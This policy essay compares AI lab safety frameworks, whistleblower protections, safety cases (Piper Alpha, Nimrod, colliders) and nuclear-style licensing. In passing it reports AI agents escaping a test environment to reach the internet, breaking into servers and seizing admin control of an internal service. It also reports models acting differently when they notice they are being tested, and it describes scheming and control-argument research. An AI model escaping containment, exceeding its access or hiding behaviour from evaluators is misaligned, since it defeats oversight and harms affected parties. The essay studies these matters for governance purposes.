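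But Anthropic could foresee competition when it made the promise, and outsiders valued the promise because it was supposed to hold under that pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have stopped giving weight to any laboratory's safety promises. They have some reason to, because if a company can rewrite a rule when it becomes hard to keep, the rule is useful as a statement of the company's current intentions but hard for outsiders to rely on.

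The new policy relies more on publication and outside review. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and a list of safety goals. The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It must also approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both a review process before internal deployment and monitoring during training and testing. As of early December, the latest version of the policy was 3.4, in force since 8 July (Anthropic, 2026).

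On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can hold back without a binding rule, and Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause. But such a company can also resume whenever it likes, and a pause in general release does not by itself stop training or internal use. Anthropic plans a separate framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

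The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and calls for regular tests to detect when a model is getting close to one. If a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. One of the company's governance bodies must judge the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extension would not obviously cover a smaller internal test of a model's hacking ability.

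| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the Risk Reports, with some external reviewers | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 version | A company governance body |
| What triggers review | A deployment, or a High or Critical capability | Periodic Risk Reports and capability thresholds | A critical capability level |
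| Internal use | Large-scale use of models rated High in cybersecurity; all development at Critical | Review before internal deployment | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board | Google's senior management |

None of these arrangements amounts to the technical authority that the Columbia board wanted. OpenAI's advisory group is closer to NASA's safety staff before 2003, because it examines the evidence but the head of the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. A board committee that can delay a release is a real check, but it meets occasionally, gets most of its information from the executives it oversees, and would not normally hear about individual tests.

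Some AI companies also write competition into their safety rules. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. The companies at least say in advance when competition might change their decisions, whereas Thiokol's managers changed their minds under commercial pressure in a private meeting.

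People can also follow written procedures instead of paying attention to hazards. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance had allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". They fear the same could happen when AI companies use powerful models internally, out of regulators' sight. They propose that companies record the trade-offs they make and the reasons for them. A later reviewer could then see that somebody had objected, although lawyers may worry about how the record would look in court.

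### Legal protection for staff who object

Engineers who are overruled inside the company can raise their concerns outside it, but they may lose their jobs. After McDonald told the Rogers Commission about the teleconference, Thiokol demoted him. The company reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the joint after members of Congress protested, but most people who object will not have a presidential commission watching how they are treated.

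American law gives nuclear workers more dependable protection. Under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, an employer may not punish a worker for reporting a safety violation to management or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or for refusing to break the law. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The Commission can separately penalise the company.

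AIR21, a law passed in 2000, gives airline workers similar rights, with 90 days to complain. It did not clearly cover companies that design and build aircraft until Congress extended it in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

Both laws rely heavily on detailed safety rules, which usually let a worker point to one that the employer seems to have broken. An AI researcher who thinks a test is reckless may have no such rule to cite. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, addresses this by protecting employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, as well as those who report a violation of the law itself. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with power over the employee or the problem. If the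 company retaliates, the burden of proof works much as it does in the nuclear law.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. If OpenAI's leaders had received such a briefing on the May sighting, they might have asked more questions before the restart.

SB 53 still leaves out many of the relevant people and dangers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so contractors and ordinary engineers who notice a problem may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who had warned in June that agents might break into another company's servers could have struggled to show that the danger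 met this threshold. The law does not list journalists or independent evaluators such as METR as permitted recipients of reports. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but it too applies mainly when they report a suspected violation of law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees across the country. It would protect reports of security flaws and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no one had broken the law. Workers could take their case to the Department of Labor and then to a jury, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive now covers violations of the AI Act and also protects contractors and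 job applicants.

Companies can also protect objectors by policy. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and bans retaliation. In early 2026 it added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions are valuable because people often notice something odd well before they are ready to accuse anyone. But the company enforces its own policy, so an employee in a dispute with senior management would probably prefer protection by statute.

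### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its review. Wang, a programme manager, coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

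The three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up or for working with outsiders. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting work and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

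In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site and warned that current employees were now afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to reduce METR's access. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety monitors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

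OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

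The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to restrict access to its secrets, and safety staff, like other employees, can violate those restrictions. OpenAI may also have legitimate reasons not to publish details about former employees. But it has not said publicly what information any of them mishandled, and by Korbak's account it did not tell him either. If one of them sued under SB 53, the case would depend largely on whether they had raised a qualifying danger with managers or officials, since conversations with METR alone would probably not count. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, which would require far more detail than it has given publicly.

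The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. An employee deciding whether to tell METR about a flaw now knows that the company's main contact with METR lost his job, but not which of his conversations, if any, broke the rules. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without revealing private details by publishing precise rules on what staff may share with approved evaluators, and by having someone outside the research leadership review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

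## Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. They must argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. If they can't, the system stays switched off, even if nobody can show that it would cause an accident. Before the Challenger launch, the burden was reversed. Robert Lund, the Thiokol executive who reversed his advice against launching, later told the Rogers Commission that his team had ended up trying, without success, to prove that the boosters would fail.

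Safety law has more often relied on specific rules, such as how thick a pipe must be or how many lifeboats a ship must carry. Companies know what such rules require, and inspectors can easily check compliance. But a company can obey every rule and still run a dangerous plant if the people who wrote the rules missed something. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Its offshore oil industry adopted them only after a disaster.

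### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, describes how Britain first tried to regulate offshore safety through detailed rules. The Sea Gem drilling rig sank in 1965, killing 13 people, and in 1971 Parliament passed a law that let ministers write such rules. Officials did not finish them until 1980. The rules on well control came last, years after the largest North Sea fields had begun production.

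On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, starting a disaster that killed 167 men. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but staff often ignored it. The explosion disabled the fire controls, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The manager did nothing effective to save the crew, many of whom waited in the accommodation block for instructions.

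Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, described the government's inspections of the platform as "superficial to the point of being of little use". But he did not think better inspections under the same rules would be enough. Detailed rules encouraged companies to aim for compliance and stop thinking about the dangers of their own platforms. Rules about individual parts also dealt poorly with dangers that arise when parts interact, as a half-repaired pump, a change of shift and other platforms' pipelines had done at Piper Alpha.

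Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The main one was that each operator should assess its own installation and submit a safety case to the regulator. The energy secretary told Parliament that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case (Hansard, 1990). The government also moved safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which licensed oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

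Regulations made in 1992 put this into law. An operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks far enough, and show that its management could keep them that low. It had to revise its safety case when circumstances changed and resubmit it every three years. In 2005, a review every five years replaced the three-yearly resubmission. An operator could be prosecuted for not following the procedures it had written into its own safety case.

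### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that the crew of an offshore platform could shelter from a gas fire for two hours. The evidence might include fire tests on the shelter's walls and timings from evacuation drills. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough. Here it might be that the test fire was as hot as any that could occur on this platform, and that workers can reach the shelter from every deck. A reviewer might accept all the test results and still reject the argument, perhaps because it assumes that neighbouring platforms would promptly shut off their gas.

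*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope of the case, meaning the conditions under which it holds. If the operator installs new equipment or doubles the crew, the old argument may no longer apply. Large safety cases contain hundreds of claims, each supported by smaller ones, and engineers often draw these cases as trees with the main claim at the top.

The main claim can't be that nothing will ever go wrong, so the law has to say how much risk is acceptable. The British test is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE first set out its approach for nuclear power stations and then extended it to other industries, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards. It divides risks into three regions, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the limits in terms of one person's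 chance of being killed in a year:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between these limits and 1 in 1 million | Take every reasonably practicable precaution |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Maintain the usual precautions |

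Most arguments are about the middle region. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court decision, requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a platform has 100 workers, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in a fire each year, and a new fire wall would halve that risk. Over 20 years the wall would prevent half a death on average. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, which makes the wall worth £500,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a wall that cost £1 million, but British law would probably require it, because twice the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. It would not require a wall that cost £50 million. If HSE prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

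### What changed offshore

By the deadline of 30 November 1995, HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations. Oil & Gas Journal reports in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE refused none, but accepted many only after operators had promised major improvements, including new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

The most encouraging numbers come from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). On 13 installations, operators expected the work promised in their safety cases to reduce deaths from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. These figures are predictions from the operators' own risk models. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the predicted improvement, and HSE acknowledged that other laws, commercial pressures and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed. The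 regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

Managers told HSE's researchers that the process had forced them to think about their largest risks, although many complained about the paperwork. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who answered a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. Almost a quarter thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, nearly the opposite of what Cullen intended.

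But in 2007, HSE reported that inspections of about 100 installations had found deteriorating pipes and valves, and companies that had trouble tracking which equipment was defective. These problems arose under a system meant to keep operators' attention on their hazards. Paterson concludes that the approach is sound but needs a regulator who looks for what the company overlooks.

Paterson also wrote in 2011 that no major disaster had yet tested the system. This is only weak evidence that safety cases work. Britain's offshore industry had suffered one accident on the scale of Piper Alpha in roughly its first quarter-century. At that rate, there was about an even chance of getting from 1992 to 2011 without another, even if safety cases did nothing. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe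 they do. They probably helped offshore, mainly by leading operators to fix things, but nobody has been able to measure how much.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared for the Ministry of Defence.

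The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. He called the result "paper safety", meaning long documents that made people feel safe but did little to protect them.

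According to the review quoted in Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA's managers reasoned similarly about damaged O-rings and falling foam. A safety case is supposed to expose such assumptions, but its writers can just as easily start from the answer their customer wants and collect documents to support it.

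The problem also arose outside the armed forces. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, Lord Cullen led another inquiry and heard that railway companies were paying consultants to write their safety cases, mainly to satisfy the regulations. Auditors checked whether companies were following their safety cases but seldom assessed the quality of the cases themselves.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe, though Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence was among those that rejected the idea. It would also help to ask someone to argue that the aircraft is dangerous, because that person would have had a good chance of noticing fuel lines next to a pipe at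 400 degrees.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety case can also fail because careful, honest people make a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at the University of Oxford, examined this possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really calculating it on the condition that their argument is sound. The full probability is:

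*P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)*

Here *X* is the disaster, and *A* means the safety argument is sound. *P(X|A)* is the experts' published number. *P(not A)* is the chance that they have used a false theory, left something out of their model or made an error in the calculation, and *P(X|not A)* is the chance of disaster if they have.

Their main example was particle colliders, machines that smash atoms or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new collider in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this evidence, Arnon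 Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz (1999) calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million.

Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in that argument, and that if it was flawed, the chance of disaster was also 1 in 1,000. These numbers are only for illustration. The formula then gives:

*P(X) = (0.00000002 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00000102*

The total is about 1 in a million, or 50 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. With six billion people on Earth at the time, the expected number of deaths rises from 120 to about 6,100. More precise calculations would hardly have helped, because even if the physicists had cut their estimate to 1 in a trillion, the total would have fallen by only about 2%.

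A safety case is much stronger with a second argument that doesn't share the assumptions of the first. In 2003 a safety review for the Large Hadron Collider dismissed the danger from microscopic black holes because theory predicted that they would evaporate at once, though nobody had ever observed this. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assumed that the black holes would not evaporate, and showed that any kind able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For a black hole to be dangerous, both the theory of evaporation and the argument from the stars would now have to be wrong.

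Expert calculations sometimes contain large mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. It is much harder to estimate *P(X|not A)*, the probability of a disaster if the argument is wrong. A flawed proof that colliders are safe doesn't make them dangerous, and someone who put that probability at 1 in a billion could accept the original estimate almost unchanged. The probability should be much higher for a system that has already shown signs of trouble, such as an aircraft with a history of fuel leaks.

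### Safety cases for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make about a dangerous capability, taken from earlier work by Joshua Clymer and others:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence is mostly poor results on tests of dangerous skills.
- **Control:** the model might try, but monitoring, restricted access and other barriers would stop it.
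- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't.
- **Deference:** another AI system, which the developer has good reason to trust, vouches for the model.

Arguments from inability are the easiest to support, and the first AI safety cases relied on them. Google DeepMind researchers published one in 2025 about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. They gave models 16 tests of their ability to evade oversight and understand their own situation, and argued that a model that failed them almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming. The leading models of the time did poorly enough to be judged safe on this basis. Buhl and colleagues expected such arguments to stop working as models improved. This has already happened in cybersecurity, since OpenAI itself rates Astra as Critical.

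Developers have published less about the other kinds. In 2024 Anthropic released three sketches of how it might argue that a more capable future model would not sabotage its work. In October 2025 it published a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, which it judged very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Anthropic's later Risk Reports continue this approach. The UK's AI Security Institute has published outlines for inability and control arguments. But no developer seems to have published a full safety case that follows a frontier model from design to retirement.

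Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that AI researchers mostly write safety cases for the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. The July break-in illustrates their point because it happened during testing. A safety case for OpenAI's test environment would have had to include the claim that the agents could not reach the internet. The team that saw them reach it in May could then have checked this against the written claim, and would have had a reason to stop the tests until someone had repaired the argument.

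The same authors suggest that developers could use the ALARP test. They say the harm from human extinction is so large that even a tiny chance of a model causing it can look like an infinite risk, and that ALARP would let a developer proceed once further precautions became grossly disproportionate. This doesn't really solve the problem, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution that reduces its probability is disproportionate. Someone would first have to assign a finite value to the harm and estimate its probability, and then decide what level of probability to forbid outright, as HSE does for workers.

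The most serious objection to AI safety cases is that developers don't yet have the evidence to support them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, none of which modern AI offers. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, which reduced the rate of covert actions in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Some of that reduction occurred because the training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested.

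The flawed-argument formula shows how demanding a numerical target would be. Buhl and colleagues give the example of limiting the chance that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to 1 in 10 million a year. If such an event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year when the safety argument was flawed, the developer would need to be more than 99.99% sure that its argument was sound. Nobody could honestly claim that much confidence in a control argument in 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May and again, by another route, in July.

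Buhl and colleagues accept that the evidence for control, trustworthiness and deference is weak, but they reply that a developer that can't make an adequate case for a system with dangerous capabilities shouldn't deploy it. This follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer, and it is a good answer to anyone who says that safety cases must wait for better science. In practice, though, a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will be tempted to write a weak case and approve it, unless an outside reviewer checks the case or a regulator has the power to reject it.

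Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, fears that writing safety cases will also make developers think less clearly. If a company has to argue that its model is safe, its staff may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. He would rather they simply gathered evidence about the risks. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires developers to gather such evidence from the start of development. The Nimrod gives Greenblatt's worry some support, because its safety case failed despite a formal method, an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser. A developer could reduce the danger by giving a separate team the same data, asking it to write the strongest case against release, and showing both documents to whoever decides.

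## Government approval and inspection

A safety case gives little protection if the company that writes it also decides whether it is good enough. Under a licensing system, a government regulator makes that decision. The company may not start work until the regulator gives permission, and the regulator can set conditions, inspect the work and later withdraw permission. The United States has controlled civilian nuclear reactors this way since the 1950s. It has no licensing law for frontier AI, although federal officials forced two models off the market in June 2026.

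### How the United States licenses a reactor

A company that wants to build a nuclear power station submits an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with thousands of pages describing the site, the reactor and what would happen in accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. As with a safety case, the applicant has to show that the plant would be safe enough. The NRC's engineers question the company in writing and repeat some of the accident calculations. A standing committee of outside experts separately advises the commissioners, and people who live nearby can contest the application at a hearing. Under the older procedure, the company goes through this process twice, once for permission to build and again for permission to operate. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for both at once.

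A nuclear plant's licence comes with detailed operating limits. For example, if one of the plant's emergency diesel generators breaks down, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it before it must shut down the reactor. The company and the regulator settle these limits before the reactor starts, so nobody has to argue about whether a fault is serious enough to act on. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts works similarly, but OpenAI can change its rule whenever it likes, while a nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval to change its limits.

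The NRC also keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two at each. They can go wherever the employees can, and the company is not allowed to warn staff that they are coming. They read the logs, attend planning meetings and watch repairs. The NRC moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An inspector at OpenAI with similar access might have connected the warnings of May and June.

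If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides a plant is dangerous, it can order an immediate shutdown and hold the hearing afterwards. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and no reactor there restarted for two years.

Officials don't always use their power to close a facility when they should. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year because they suspected cracks in its lid. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to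 spare the company money.

### Regulators that also promote their industry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exists because its predecessor had two conflicting jobs. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of neglecting safety. At hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as promised. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, gave licensing and inspection to the NRC, and gave research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The government also made the split because, after the 1973 oil crisis, it wanted an agency that could concentrate on energy supply.

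The split helped less than its supporters hoped, at least at first. The NRC inherited most of its regulatory staff and rules from the old commission. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced how the NRC regulated.

Japan did not fully separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion until after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power to a nuclear plant's cooling systems and three reactors melted down. At the time, the safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. It described the relationship as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes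 to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

The commission found that both the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem. The regulators had also told nuclear operators that they need not plan for a long blackout, and then asked the operators to write the justification. The companies knew more about reactors than the officials did, which made it easier for them to resist new rules. Japan set up a new regulator outside the ministry in September 2012.

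### What American governments can do to a developer

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must report on internal use, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The definition of catastrophic risk, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it can include dangers that arise before release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

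New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. An earlier version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

Neither law requires a developer to get approval for anything. California can punish a company that breaks its own framework but not one that writes a weak framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. SB 53 also doesn't let the state order a company to stop a test, which may be one reason the state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the much older law of public nuisance.

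In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" giving the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The legal scholar J. Benton Heath wrote in Just Security that the order disclaims any mandatory licence, and that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress. Heath expected the courts to block any attempt to do so.

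On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice but to cut everyone off. Both models returned on 1 July.

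On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of customers vetted by the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best way to get wider access approved.

Conner calls the result a *de facto* licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly argued in June that a programme the government described as voluntary had become involuntary preapproval. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to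 release details.

These writers are right that a developer can no longer count on releasing its strongest model without the government's agreement. But a nuclear licence also comes with published criteria, written reasons and a right to a hearing. Without those, a developer can't prepare for the review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit military use of its models.

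Controlling releases also does little to reduce danger during development. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed the government's restrictions on which customers could use GPT-5.6. The same day, OpenAI lost control of unreleased models in its research network, where agents took administrator-level control of an internal service.

### The European Union's powers and the research exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models don't need a licence, but they must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations. They must then assess and reduce any serious risks the model poses. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and restrict a model's sale in Europe. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever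 is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

These powers may not cover the kind of testing that went wrong at OpenAI. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market or into service. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, and some lawyers were arguing that the exemption covered such tests.

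There are two main arguments against that reading. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer arranges to collect data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment. Second, it would be odd if a developer were exempt because its containment failed, though the Act's text seems to allow this.

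The better argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to address risks that come from development as well as from use. Because this duty applies to models on the European market, it would cover a product such as GPT-5.6 Sol more easily than the research model behind most of the July activity, which OpenAI never meant to release. The break-in also happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, it will have to decide how far the exemption goes.

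### What would trigger a power to stop a model

Several American proposals would give the federal government a clearer power to intervene. The one from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to nuclear licensing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Most of the others would let developers proceed until something triggers an order to stop. After the July break-in, for example, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

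The most detailed plan for routine supervision is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would have the government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and examine each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Each framework would have to specify when the developer must stop. If officials and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. The plan also includes an emergency power for dangers the standards did not cover.

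The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use upon finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would also cover modified versions of the model unless it exempted them. This would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff at first missed one saved version.

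Anthropic's draft bill became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to lawmakers. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the main trigger as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

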